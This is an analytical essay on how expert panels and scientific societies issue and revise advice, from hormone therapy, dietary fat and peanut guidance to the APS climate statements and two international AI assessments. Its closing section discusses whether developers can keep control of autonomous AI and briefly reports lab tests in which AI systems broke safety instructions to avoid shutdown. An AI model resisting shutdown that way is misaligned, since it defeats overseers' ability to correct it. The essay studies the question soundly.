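| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | 5 fewer |

If the observational studies had been right, the hormone group should have had about 12 fewer heart events than the 30 in the placebo group. Instead it had 7 more. The added risk to any one woman was small, about one extra heart event per 290 women over five years. But the treatment was meant to prevent disease in healthy people, so even a small net harm defeated its purpose.

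The trial of estrogen alone ended in 2004. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports that the rate of heart disease was 6% lower with estrogen, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the rate of stroke was 35% higher. Estrogen alone did not raise the risk of breast cancer, and over 13 years the women who had taken it had fewer cases. The two treatments differed in their harms, but neither protected the women as a whole from heart disease.

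#### What the panels could have known

The prediction most likely failed because healthier women chose to take hormones. Moy and Realini raised this possibility in *Guidelines For Postmenopausal Preventive Hormone Therapy* in 1993, months after the College published its guideline. They warned that neither calculation nor pooling could correct for it and that only trials could measure the benefit.

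In 1996 the task force also noted that estrogen users were thinner, richer and better educated than other women, exercised more and saw doctors more often. But it decided that these differences were "unlikely to account for the large and consistent effects seen in multiple studies". Consistency is weak reassurance, because every study could share the same bias.

The task force's own review contained other warning signs. Women who took estrogen for longer had no extra protection, and pooled studies showed no effect on stroke, although many of the same things cause strokes and heart attacks. The task force explained the stroke result by saying that cholesterol matters less for stroke than for heart attacks. It also expected the coming trials to provide "more reliable estimates of the magnitude of these benefits", which assumed that the benefits existed.

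#### Age and the 2025 warning labels

The women in the trials were 63 on average, while the calculations in the 1992 guideline were for a woman of 50. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes the resulting "timing hypothesis", that hormones are safer, and perhaps beneficial, if women start them near menopause. A reanalysis published in September 2025 found no increase in heart problems among women in their 50s, an increase among those in their 70s and unclear results in between. This is good news for a 52-year-old with severe hot flashes, but it does not show that hormones protect the heart, as was originally claimed.

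Many doctors had drawn too broad a lesson from the 2002 results. Hormone prescriptions fell sharply for women of all ages, including younger women who wanted relief from symptoms. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a boxed warning, its most serious kind, to hormone products. JoAnn Manson, who helped lead the Women's Health Initiative, told OPB that without the box, people might pay more attention to how the findings differed by age and health.

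On 10 November 2025, the US health department announced that the FDA would remove heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on menopause hormone therapy, but that the box on estrogen-only products would still warn of cancer of the womb lining. Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026) notes that the heart and breast cancer risks remain further down the label, and that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists approved of the change. The FDA cleared the first six new labels on 12 February 2026 (FDA, 2026). It cleared three more, for estrogen patches, on 30 October, according to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026).

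The new labels are easier to defend than the process the FDA used to decide on them. Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* reports that the labels mostly match current medical guidelines. But the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, did not consult one of the agency's standing advisory committees. He invited a dozen doctors and researchers instead. Most already favoured the drugs, and many prescribed them or consulted for their makers. Nearly 80 researchers wrote to ask for an advisory committee meeting.

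HHS also made claims that went well beyond the labels, saying that women who start hormones early may cut their risk of cardiovascular disease by as much as 50% and of Alzheimer's disease by 35%. The first figure is larger than the estimate in the pooled observational studies of the 1990s. Researchers dispute these claims, and the Women's Health Initiative is a good reason to want a trial before believing them.

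### Dietary fat

In 1977 a US Senate committee, not a scientific panel, published national dietary goals. It wanted Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, with no more than 10% from saturated fat, the kind found in butter and fatty meat. In 1984 the NIH's consensus conference on cholesterol gave the goals scientific backing by recommending a similar diet.

The case for the diet rested on three claims: saturated fat raises cholesterol, high cholesterol is associated with heart disease, and a drug that lowered cholesterol had prevented heart attacks in high-risk men. Each had some support, but there was no good evidence that healthy people who changed their diet would live longer or have fewer heart attacks.

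In 2015, Zoë Harcombe and colleagues reviewed the randomised diet trials available by 1983. They found six, with 2,467 participants, all men and most already ill. There were 370 deaths in the groups that changed their diet and 370 in the groups that did not. The relative risk of dying from heart disease was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.25).

Harcombe is a critic of low-fat advice and has written diet books, so she had a stake in the answer, but anyone can check the trials. Her result shows that the advice lacked support from trials, not that it was wrong. The interval includes a 22% fall in deaths from heart disease, which would have been a worthwhile benefit. The trials also tested different diets, and some replaced animal fat with vegetable oil instead of cutting fat. The 1984 panel could have done this analysis with the methods of its time and told the public that the diet was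 reasonable but unproven.

In 1980 a board of the National Academy of Sciences disagreed with the Senate committee and declined to recommend that all healthy adults eat less fat and cholesterol. Critics attacked some of the board's members for their ties to the food industry, and its report lost much of its credibility. The conflicts of interest were real, but the board's reluctance to recommend eating less total fat now looks justified, so readers who judged the two sides only by their funding would have been wrong on that point.

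#### Total fat and saturated fat

The Women's Health Initiative also included a diet trial, which assigned 48,835 women either to a low-fat diet with more fruit, vegetables and grains or to their usual diet. In 2006, after about eight years, the investigators reported that the low-fat group had no fewer strokes and only 3% less heart disease, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The women on the diet aimed to get 20% of their calories from fat, but by the sixth year they were getting about 29%, compared with 37% in the other group. A stricter diet might have done more, but a goal that these women could not reach with years of counselling was unlikely to work as advice to the general public.

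The limit on total fat disappeared in stages. The US dietary guidelines of 2005 replaced the 30% ceiling with a range of 20 to 35%, and in 2015 the government's advisory committee proposed no upper limit. By then most nutrition researchers thought that the type of fat mattered more than the amount. People who cut fat often replaced it with white bread and sugar, which did not improve their heart health.

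The diet trial barely tested saturated fat, since the two groups' intake differed by only about 3% of calories. A 2020 Cochrane review pooled trials that did try to reduce it. Over at least two years, people who ate less saturated fat had about 17% fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but there was little or no difference in deaths. The reviewers rated the first finding as moderate certainty. This evidence is better than what the panel had in 1984, and it supports limiting saturated fat, though less strongly than decades of confident advice suggested.

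The argument over saturated fat continues. The US dietary guidelines of January 2026 kept the limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat but also recommended full-fat dairy and named butter and beef tallow as options for cooking. On 2,000 calories a day, the limit allows about 22 grams. Three cups of whole milk and a tablespoon of butter contain about 21, which leaves almost nothing for meat, cheese and other foods.

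### Peanuts in infancy

In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy, such as those with a family history, not to give them peanuts until the age of three. Waiting seemed safer because a young child's immune system might react badly to peanut. Some small studies had looked at avoiding several foods at once, but no trial had shown that delaying peanuts prevented peanut allergy.

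The advice did not seem to be working. In telephone surveys of American families, the share of children with a reported peanut or tree nut allergy rose from 0.6% in 1997 to 2.1% in 2008. The increase did not prove that avoidance was to blame, since allergies were rising for other reasons too. In 2008 the academy concluded that there was no convincing evidence for delay and withdrew the advice.

The same year, Gideon Du Toit, Gideon Lack and colleagues compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel. About 1.85% of those in Britain were allergic to peanuts, against 0.17% in Israel, where babies commonly eat a peanut snack. The comparison was observational and could have misled them in the same way as the hormone studies, so they treated it as a reason to run a trial.

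That trial, Learning Early about Peanut Allergy (LEAP), enrolled 640 infants between 4 and 11 months old who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The researchers excluded infants who already reacted strongly to a skin test. They randomly assigned the rest to eat peanut regularly or avoid it until the age of five, and published the results in 2015:

| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut |
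|---|---|---|
| Negative | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Mildly positive | 35.3% | 10.6% |

Among infants with a negative allergy test, avoiding peanut led to about 12 more peanut allergies for every 100 children. The old advice had therefore probably caused some of the allergies it was meant to prevent, at least in children whose parents followed it. In 2017 an expert panel convened by the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recommended introducing peanut to the highest-risk infants at four to six months, after an allergy test, and to those with milder eczema at around six months.

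Even without the result of LEAP, the 2000 committee could have known that it was guessing. Telling parents to withhold a food is an intervention, and the committee had no more evidence that avoidance was safe than that it worked. Avoidance seemed to need less evidence than a drug would because it looked like the cautious choice.

### Honest updating or a bad process?

Even well-supported advice sometimes turns out to be wrong, so a reversal alone does not show that a panel did poor work. It is fairer to judge the panel by whether it claimed more than its evidence could support at the time.

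The 1992 hormone guideline does fairly well on this test. It acknowledged that it had no trials, published its estimates and left the decision to patients. The task force did worse in 1996, when it argued away the main objection. The 1984 panel went well beyond its evidence by recommending the diet to nearly everyone. The peanut committee had the least evidence, although the academy deserves credit for withdrawing its advice seven years before LEAP.

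All three pieces of advice were for people who were not yet ill. Moy and Realini pointed out that a healthy woman has no assurance that a preventive drug will benefit her personally, whereas a woman treated for hot flashes can expect relief. A healthy woman is also unlikely to notice if the drug fails. If she has a heart attack while taking hormones, her doctor cannot tell whether the hormones delayed it, caused it or did nothing. Panels that advise healthy people can therefore learn less from ordinary practice and have more reason to wait for a trial.

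### Did the grade of evidence give a warning?

Neuman and colleagues' data suggest that it often does. They compared recommendations by the type of evidence behind them:

| Evidence for the recommendation | Kept in the next edition |
|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% |
| One randomised trial or observational studies | 81.0% |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% |

Recommendations based on opinion were nearly three times as likely to be dropped or weakened as those based on several trials. Panels still downgraded or reversed 3.8% of the recommendations based on several trials, according to NEJM Journal Watch. After adjusting for differences between guidelines, Neuman and colleagues found that recommendations based on several trials were much more durable than the rest, with little difference between those based on opinion and those based on a single trial or observational studies.

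This seems to conflict with Gartlehner and colleagues' finding that GRADE ratings predicted poorly whether estimates would stay stable. But the two studies measured different things, and a panel can keep a recommendation even if the estimated benefit shrinks. Opinion-based advice may also look more durable than it should because fewer people test it.

The three cases fit the pattern, because none of the panels had several trials of what it recommended. But they are weak evidence for the pattern, since they are famous for having failed. Grading the evidence would have helped most with hormones, because the pooled numbers looked so convincing. Under GRADE, a reduction of 37 to 44% is too small to raise the rating of observational studies above low. A panel using the system would have had to call the heart benefit uncertain or explain why it was making an exception.

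### How long the withdrawal took

| Advice | First issued | Main trial against it | Advice withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones to protect the heart | 1992 guideline | 1998 (HERS) and 2002 | 2002 for combined hormones, 2005 for estrogen alone |
| A 30% limit on total fat | 1977 | 2006 | Loosened in 2005, no limit proposed in 2015 |
| No peanuts before age three | 2000 | 2015 | 2008 |

The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force began to reverse the advice on hormone therapy within months of the 2002 trial results. *Hormone Therapy for the Prevention of Chronic Conditions in Postmenopausal Women* (2005) completed the change, after the trial of estrogen alone had ended. Most of the delay came earlier, during the wait for a trial large enough to settle the question. The Women's Health Initiative began recruiting in 1993, when the advice was already in print and millions of women were taking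 the drugs.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues argue that doctors resist giving up established practices and do so slowly, and they want practices tested in trials before they spread. The hormone case shows that doctors can also abandon a practice quickly when a trial finds harm and newspapers report it. Advice on dietary fat changed more slowly, perhaps because the trial found a lack of benefit but no harm. By then food companies had also spent years selling low-fat products, and a generation of Americans had learned to check labels for fat.

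## Position statements by scientific societies

The American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional society, issued the failed advice on peanuts without a government commission. Scientific societies issue many such texts, called position statements, and politicians and journalists often cite them as the view of a whole profession.

A position statement may fit on a single page, whereas an assessment answers a client's question, usually at book length and after outside review. Typically a small committee drafts the statement and an elected council adopts it, often without a systematic review or a vote of the members. In the summer of 2025, for example, leaders of the American Geophysical Union nominated writing panels to update several statements and planned to show members the drafts later in the year (AGU 2025). The American Anthropological Association wants its statements to represent "as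 broad a consensus of AAA members as possible", according to its *Policy and Procedure for Statements*, but a council can only guess at that consensus unless it asks the members.

### How the American Physical Society makes a statement

The American Physical Society (APS) has more than 50,000 members. It rewrote its procedure after a long dispute over climate change, and the current version is in APS's *Board and Council Joint Oversight Policies and Procedures* (2026):

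1. Any member can propose a statement to the Panel on Public Affairs, which decides whether to draft one.
2. The panel writes the draft. The society's Council comments on it, and the Board of Directors votes on whether to send it to the members.
3. Members have at least 30 days to comment.
4. The panel decides whether the comments justify any changes, and gives the Board and the Council a spoken summary of them.
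5. The Board votes, then the Council. Neither may edit the text, and a second rejection normally ends the process.

The Council must renew or archive each statement after five years. Anyone with a conflict of interest has to withdraw from the whole process, and the society's president decides doubtful cases. The Board can issue its own statements more quickly, but these lapse after a year.

These rules let members comment but not vote, and they do not require a systematic review. The panel's chair only has to make sure that the draft draws on suitable expertise among the members. Under the rules described by APS (2022), the Council elected 13 of the panel's members, so it had chosen many of the people who wrote the statements it approved.

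### The word "incontrovertible"

Geophysicists asked the American Physical Society (APS) to sign their climate statement, but the APS Council decided to write its own, the society's first. A panel produced a draft, which the Council revised and adopted on 18 November 2007 with one dissenting vote, according to APS News' *Climate Statement Gets Renewed Scrutiny* (2009). No one had systematically asked the society's members for their views.

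The APS statement on climate change, reprinted in full in Physics Today's *APS clarifies its statement on climate change* (2010), had fewer than 160 words. One line caused most of the trouble: "The evidence is incontrovertible: Global warming is occurring." Read strictly, "incontrovertible" applies only to the warming, not to its cause. But the opening sentence had already said, without qualification, that human emissions were affecting the climate, so many readers applied the word to both.

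In May 2009 Robert Austin, a councillor of the American Physical Society, proposed replacing the society's climate change statement with a much more sceptical one. Signatories of a supporting petition claimed that recent temperature changes were "neither exceptional nor persistent" and that climate models were too unreliable to separate human from natural causes. Physics World's *APS rejects plea to alter stance on climate change* (2009) reported 160 signatories. The technology consultant John Mashey, quoted in DeSmog's *Another Silly Climate Petition Exposed* (2009), counted 206. Either number is less than half a percent of the society's 47,000 members.

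Most of the other 99.5% of members probably never saw the petition, so the lack of their signatures does not show that they agreed with the statement. Members' emails to the councillors are slightly better evidence of their views. Shortly before the vote, Harold Lewis, one of the petitioners, emailed a large number of members and urged them to write to the Council. Lucibella reported in APS News that one councillor had sorted his first 180 replies and found that 63% supported the statement with little or no change and 37% opposed it. These replies are not a reliable measure of the membership either, because people who feel strongly are more likely to write, but they suggest that the critics were a larger minority than the 0.5% who signed the petition.

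The society's president asked six physicists, led by Daniel Kleppner of MIT, to advise the Council. They recommended keeping the statement but asking the panel to review its "clarity and tone". On 8 November 2009 nobody, including Austin, voted for Austin's replacement text. The Council then voted 27 to 5 to send the existing statement back to the panel, according to APS News' *Council Keeps Current Climate Change Statement*. William Happer, a leading petitioner, called this "a big victory", which the society denied.

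### The 2010 commentary and two resignations

A four-person subcommittee spoke to climate scientists by teleconference and drafted a commentary to accompany the statement. In February 2010 the society emailed it to 46,034 members, the first time it had systematically asked all of them about a statement. APS News' *Council Passes Addendum to Climate Change Statement* (2010) reports that 5,805 looked at it and 1,767 commented. The subcommittee classed 55% of the comments as favourable and 26% as unfavourable. The favourable comments came from about 2% of the members emailed, and several councillors pointed out that the percentages were probably unrepresentative. The comments led to substantial changes in the draft, and the Council approved the revised version by 31 votes to 2.

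The American Physical Society's *Climate Change Commentary* (2010) called the evidence for warming "compelling" but remarked that scientists seldom use the word "incontrovertible", which the society kept in its 2007 statement, because their work involves questioning accepted ideas. The commentary was meant to clarify the 2007 statement, but it made a weaker claim about the human contribution. The statement had said without qualification that emissions affect the climate. The commentary said that it was "increasingly difficult to rule out" that rising carbon dioxide was causing a non-negligible amount of warming, so readers could now quote the society for either a firm claim or a hesitant one.

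Lewis resigned from the American Physical Society (APS) in October 2010 after 67 years as a member. In his letter, *Prof. Hal W. Lewis resigns from the American Physical Society* (2010), he called global warming a "scam" driven by research money. He also claimed that a few people had apparently written the 2007 statement over lunch, and that Kleppner's committee had never met or spoken to a sceptic. According to Physics World's *APS responds to climate-change accusations* (2010), APS replied that its officers and elected leaders had no financial stake in climate funding, and that few of its members worked on climate. Lewis offered no evidence that money had influenced the statement. His complaints about procedure were stronger, because the Council had adopted the statement in the members' name without consulting them.

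Ivar Giaever, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics, resigned from the American Physical Society (APS) in September 2011. He objected to the word "incontrovertible" in the society's statement, which he read broadly as describing the evidence for man-made climate change. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize-winning physicist quits APS over climate change* (2011) noted that Giaever had never worked on climate science. This is a fair reason to give his opinion less weight, but most of the councillors who adopted the statement had not worked on climate science either.

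In April 2011 the society's Council gave its first approval to a bylaw that guaranteed members a comment period and barred the Council from editing drafts, which it had done in 2007.

### The 2014 workshop

The next review started in 2013 under Steven Koonin, who later helped write the Energy Department's 2025 climate report. On 8 January 2014 his five-person subcommittee questioned six climate scientists for a day in Brooklyn. William Collins, Isaac Held and Benjamin Santer broadly represented the mainstream view, and John Christy, Judith Curry and Richard Lindzen were known for challenging parts of it.

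According to APS's workshop transcript, *Climate Change Statement Review Workshop* (2014), Koonin wanted to hear the IPCC's view and those of experts who "credibly take significant issue" with it. He limited the workshop to physical science and warned the speakers that "unsupported appeals to authority just aren't going to fly" with physicists. Some blogs reported that APS had appointed the three critics to its drafting panel, but APS (2014) denied this.

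Inviting three speakers from each side was a good way to find weak points in the evidence, because the critics were most likely to know them. But the even split misrepresented opinion in the field, where critics were a small minority. The society reduced this problem by publishing the full transcript, so anyone could judge the arguments instead of counting the speakers. The National Academies, by contrast, keep their committees' deliberations closed.

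Koonin's subcommittee reported in February 2014, and a different subcommittee presented the first draft of a new statement in June. Koonin left the panel in October, saying he wanted to publicly promote his own opinions on climate science (Johnson 2014, *Review of APS Climate Change Statement "Going Smoothly"*). Members commented on the draft in April and May 2015, and the APS Council adopted it that November.

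### What changed in the wording

The Council replaced the statement again in 2021. The main differences between APS's *15.3 Statement on Earth's Changing Climate* (2015), APS's *Statement on Earth’s Changing Climate* (2021) and the original are:

| | 2007 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Emissions "affect the Earth's climate" | An "increasingly dominant effect" on warming since the mid-twentieth century | Greenhouse gases are "the dominant driver" of that warming |
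| Natural causes | Not mentioned | Natural variability is "significant" | Not mentioned |
| Harm | Significant disruptions are "likely" without action | A "risk" of significant disruptions | A "risk" of significant disruptions |
| Emissions | "We must reduce" them, "beginning now" | Supports actions to reduce them | Repeats that support |
| Evidence cited | None | The IPCC's 2013 report | IPCC reports from 2018 to 2021 |

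Scientific American's *Physicists Battle over the Meaning of "Incontrovertible" in Global Warming Fight* (2015) reported that the society's 2015 draft no longer called the evidence "incontrovertible". APS (2015) insisted that the draft was not a "step back". Each had a point. The claim about causes became stronger, from saying that emissions "affect" the climate, which would be true even if they caused only a tenth of the warming, to saying that human influence is dominant. The claim about harm became weaker because the draft described harm as a risk, and a risk need not be likely. The demand for immediate cuts became a milder statement of support. Dropping "incontrovertible" mattered less than any of these changes because the new text still treated warming as an observed fact.

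The 2021 revision removed most of the remaining caveats. In 2015 the society had acknowledged difficulties in observing, interpreting and projecting climate change. The 2021 statement dropped the first two, kept projection, and added difficulties in adapting to and mitigating climate change. The panel approved the draft by 12 votes to 1 (APS, *POPA OCT 2021 Meeting Minutes*, 2021), and the Council approved it unanimously (Barnstone, *APS Council Approves Revised Statement on Earth’s Changing Climate*, 2022). Under the five-year rule, the statement is due for review in November 2026.

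In a note to the 2021 statement, the society says that it took its evidence from IPCC reports. This makes the statement better documented than the 2007 one, but it does not independently confirm the IPCC's findings. Someone who cites the IPCC and a dozen societies that relied on it has cited much the same evidence thirteen times. The societies add only their own experts' judgement that the IPCC's work is sound.

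### Should a society speak for its members?

Supporters argue that societies owe the public their expertise, especially on questions where most people cannot judge the evidence. If societies stayed silent, the public would hear mainly from individual scientists who wanted attention or had a product to defend. On climate change, for example, physicists can explain how gases absorb radiation and how energy moves through fluids. The Brown University physicist John Bradley Marston told Inside Climate News that basic physics explains the heart of the climate problem.

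One objection is that members never delegated this judgement to their society. Many join for the journals and conferences, and they may elect councillors without knowing their views on energy policy. Lewis argued similarly when he wrote that the American Physical Society no longer represented him. A referendum would answer this objection, but Lucibella reported that the councillor James Brasseur was "totally against" one, because members might vote for something scientifically unsound. A vote could establish what physicists think, which is what people usually claim when they cite the society's climate statement, though Brasseur was right that it cannot establish how the climate works.

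Another objection is that a society can use its authority in one subject to make claims about another. In 2007 the APS Council predicted disruption to "social systems, security and human health", on which physicists have no special knowledge. Expertise also varies within physics. In 2025 the society's group on climate science had nearly 700 members, about 1.4% of the society's membership. The later statements partly meet this objection by citing the IPCC, whose authors include specialists in these fields. The APS now also requires fast-track Board statements to concern physicists' professional lives or questions on which scientific evidence can inform the public, according to its *Policy Statements* page.

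In September 2025, the society's chief executive told the Energy Department that the department's climate report was "directly at odds" with the society's statement. To support the statement's standing, Bagger (2025) noted in *APS Public Comment to the Department of Energy* that the society had evaluated more than 1,500 member comments in 2015 and 2021. That shows members had a chance to object, but not how many did. Societies could easily publish the council's vote and a breakdown of the comments with each statement. They could also survey the members who work on the subject and report their answers separately.

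### Do statements persuade people?

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effects of the scientific journal Nature's 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden by telling a randomly chosen group of participants about it. Trump supporters who were told trusted Nature much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden supporters' trust rose little if at all, and Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

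The result does not show that ordinary position statements reduce trust, because endorsing a candidate is very different from saying that greenhouse gases warm the planet. It is more relevant to statements such as "We must reduce emissions", which many Americans associate with one party. Experiments on communicating scientific agreement are more encouraging. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, found that telling people how many climate scientists agree corrected their estimates of that agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change. It did not increase their support for public action. Neither experiment tested a society's statement. A direct test would show people the same finding with and without a society's name, and with and without a policy demand.

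### Rival vaccine schedules

A medical society's statement can directly affect what patients receive. The American Academy of Pediatrics had coordinated its childhood vaccine schedule with the government's since the 1990s. The two schedules diverged in 2025, when Health Secretary Kennedy narrowed the federal recommendations and replaced the government's vaccine committee. In May he announced that the CDC would stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. In August the academy published its own schedule, which recommended the vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists continued to recommend it during pregnancy.

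The academy's process resembled that of other societies. Specialists on its Committee on Infectious Diseases wrote the recommendations, and its board approved them without a vote of the members. The old federal committee had been more open, since it debated and voted in public and published its evidence reviews. The academy's advantage over the new federal committee was therefore expertise rather than transparency. Outside researchers at the University of Minnesota's Vaccine Integrity Project also reviewed recent studies of the COVID-19, flu and RSV vaccines and presented their results publicly in August 2025.

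AHIP, the main trade association for health insurers, said in September 2025 that until the end of 2026 its members would cover all vaccines recommended as of 1 September 2025. That date came before the new committee's September meeting, so insurers would still cover any vaccine that the committee stopped recommending at the meeting.

California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance and issued joint recommendations close to those of the medical societies. Pennsylvania let pharmacists rely on the societies' advice, which mattered because many states tie pharmacists' powers to the federal recommendations. By contrast, Florida's leaders announced plans to end all school vaccine requirements.

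The gap widened in January 2026, when the CDC cut its routine childhood schedule and the academy kept recommending the vaccines the CDC had removed, including those against rotavirus and hepatitis A. The court ruling in March blocked the cuts. Doctors could legally follow either schedule throughout, and the main societies of paediatricians, obstetricians and family doctors all advised them to go beyond the government's schedule on COVID-19 vaccination. This advice does not show what individual doctors did.

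About half of American children qualify for free vaccines through a federal programme, Vaccines for Children. By law, the federal committee decides which vaccines the programme covers, so the academy cannot make it buy a vaccine that the academy advises doctors to give.

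## The expert assessments of AI that already exist

Two bodies regularly publish international assessments of AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit. The other is a scientific panel that the UN created in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the first and co-chairs the second. Both write for governments, but neither needs governments to approve its text, whereas the IPCC needs their approval for its summaries.

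### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report came out in an interim version in May 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and makes no specific policy recommendations.

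Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute and at Mila, Bengio's research institute, run the secretariat. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who give "technical feedback only". Governments therefore cannot remove text from the report, but they also have less reason to feel bound by it. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, which had a nominee on the first edition's panel.

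The contributors hold differing views. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, have argued that AI should be treated as a "normal technology". But the team's description of its process omits how it chose the writers, so outsiders cannot judge whether it aimed for balance.

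The second edition uses evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between kinds of evidence but do not grade it formally. They describe the evidence for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, as robust. For risks that may arise from future systems, they rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. An asterisk in the references marks work that comes largely from AI companies, which helps readers spot a possible conflict of interest.

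Subject experts review early drafts. The advisory panel, the senior advisers and outside organisations then review a combined draft. The outside reviewers of the 2026 edition included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These companies know things about their systems that outsiders do not, but they were commenting on an assessment of their own products. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate". Their description of the process mentions no equivalent of the IPCC's review editors or the National Academies' monitors, who check whether authors have dealt with objections.

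According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or of any other individual who worked on it. Nobody has agreed to all of it, so it is not a consensus statement in the usual sense. The writers describe disagreements in the text. For example, they explain that some economists expect new jobs to offset the ones AI replaces, while others think automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. They do not say how many experts hold each view.

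The 2026 edition is narrower than the first. It concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. It also adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress. Publishing several scenarios makes it easier for a group to include an extreme possibility without presenting it as the group's prediction. The IPCC struggled to do this with Antarctic ice in 2007.

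An annual report on AI goes out of date quickly, so the team published two shorter updates in 2025, one on capabilities in October and one on safeguards in November. The UN panel cites research in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would be three to eight times as long after a year.

### The UN panel

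The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The vote shows broad political support for the panel, but countries that voted for it may still reject its findings.

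The panel's members come from 37 countries, with no more than two from any one country. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* also describes them as independent of any company. That claim is harder to accept because one member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. The National Academies would normally bar such a member. An exception may be justified here because few people outside the companies have worked on the most advanced systems. But the panel's first report lists members' countries and not their employers, so readers have to look up these ties themselves.

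The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that preliminary report in about three months. The members first met in March 2026, held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published on 1 July. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting but answered to the panel on content. The panel's account of its process mentions no outside review before publication and describes the report as a basis for "wider consultation with external experts".

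An outside reviewer might have caught some mistakes. The executive summary claims that automated chemistry laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold. The main text says only that they produced more than ten times as much data, which may not lead to ten times as many discoveries. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting date is 1940 and the claim covers only the United States. Neither mistake affects the panel's main warnings, but many officials will read only the summary.

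The panel also has no published system for grading evidence. It cites peer-reviewed studies, preprints and company announcements without rating how reliable each finding is. It does, however, list seven areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on jobs and the environment. The UN resolution excludes military AI from the panel's remit.

According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the panel was deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. In the report's disclaimer, members similarly affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous"), and nobody has to endorse every point. This rule prevents one member from vetoing a claim that everyone else accepts. But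 the panel does not define "broad" and published no votes or dissents, so readers cannot tell whether 39 members supported a finding or 25.

This is a missed opportunity, because the panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. The panel does this well for economic growth, where it sets out forecasts that differ by a factor of ten and explains the assumptions behind them. It does much less to document disagreements about the control of AI systems.

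The next annual report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. Until then, the panel plans to publish shorter briefs on urgent topics. The extra time should allow for outside review.

### Can developers keep control of highly autonomous systems?

Both bodies address this question, but they word their answers differently:

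| Where the wording appears | What it says about control |
|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, summary (February 2026) | Current systems "lack the capabilities" to escape human control, but are "improving in relevant areas" |
| UN report, summary (July 2026) | Reliable methods for keeping control "are lacking", and there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions |
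| UN report, section on security | Keeping agents controllable is among several "unsolved problems" |
| UN report, section on governance | Reliable methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped" |

The two reports are compatible. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, and judged that the systems of 2025 could not cause this. The UN panel mainly assessed the methods for keeping control, which could be poor even if no system can yet exploit their weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues' judgement also depends on evidence from before December 2025, so it should not be applied to newer systems.

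The UN panel's wording varies more than it should. "Lacking" suggests that no reliable methods exist, while "underdeveloped" suggests that some exist but need work. The panel's only source for "underdeveloped" is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper on designing AI systems that do not resist correction. That paper can show that researchers recognised the problem in 2015, but not that it remained unsolved in 2026. The panel may well be right, and it mentions more recent evidence elsewhere, such as laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But it does not link that evidence to its conclusion, as the IPCC's requirement for a traceable account would have demanded.

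Neither group's description of its methods defines a scale of certainty. Bengio and colleagues use words such as "likely" and "plausible" without giving them probabilities. The UN panel often uses "may". For example, it warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the means of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader could take "may" here to mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance.

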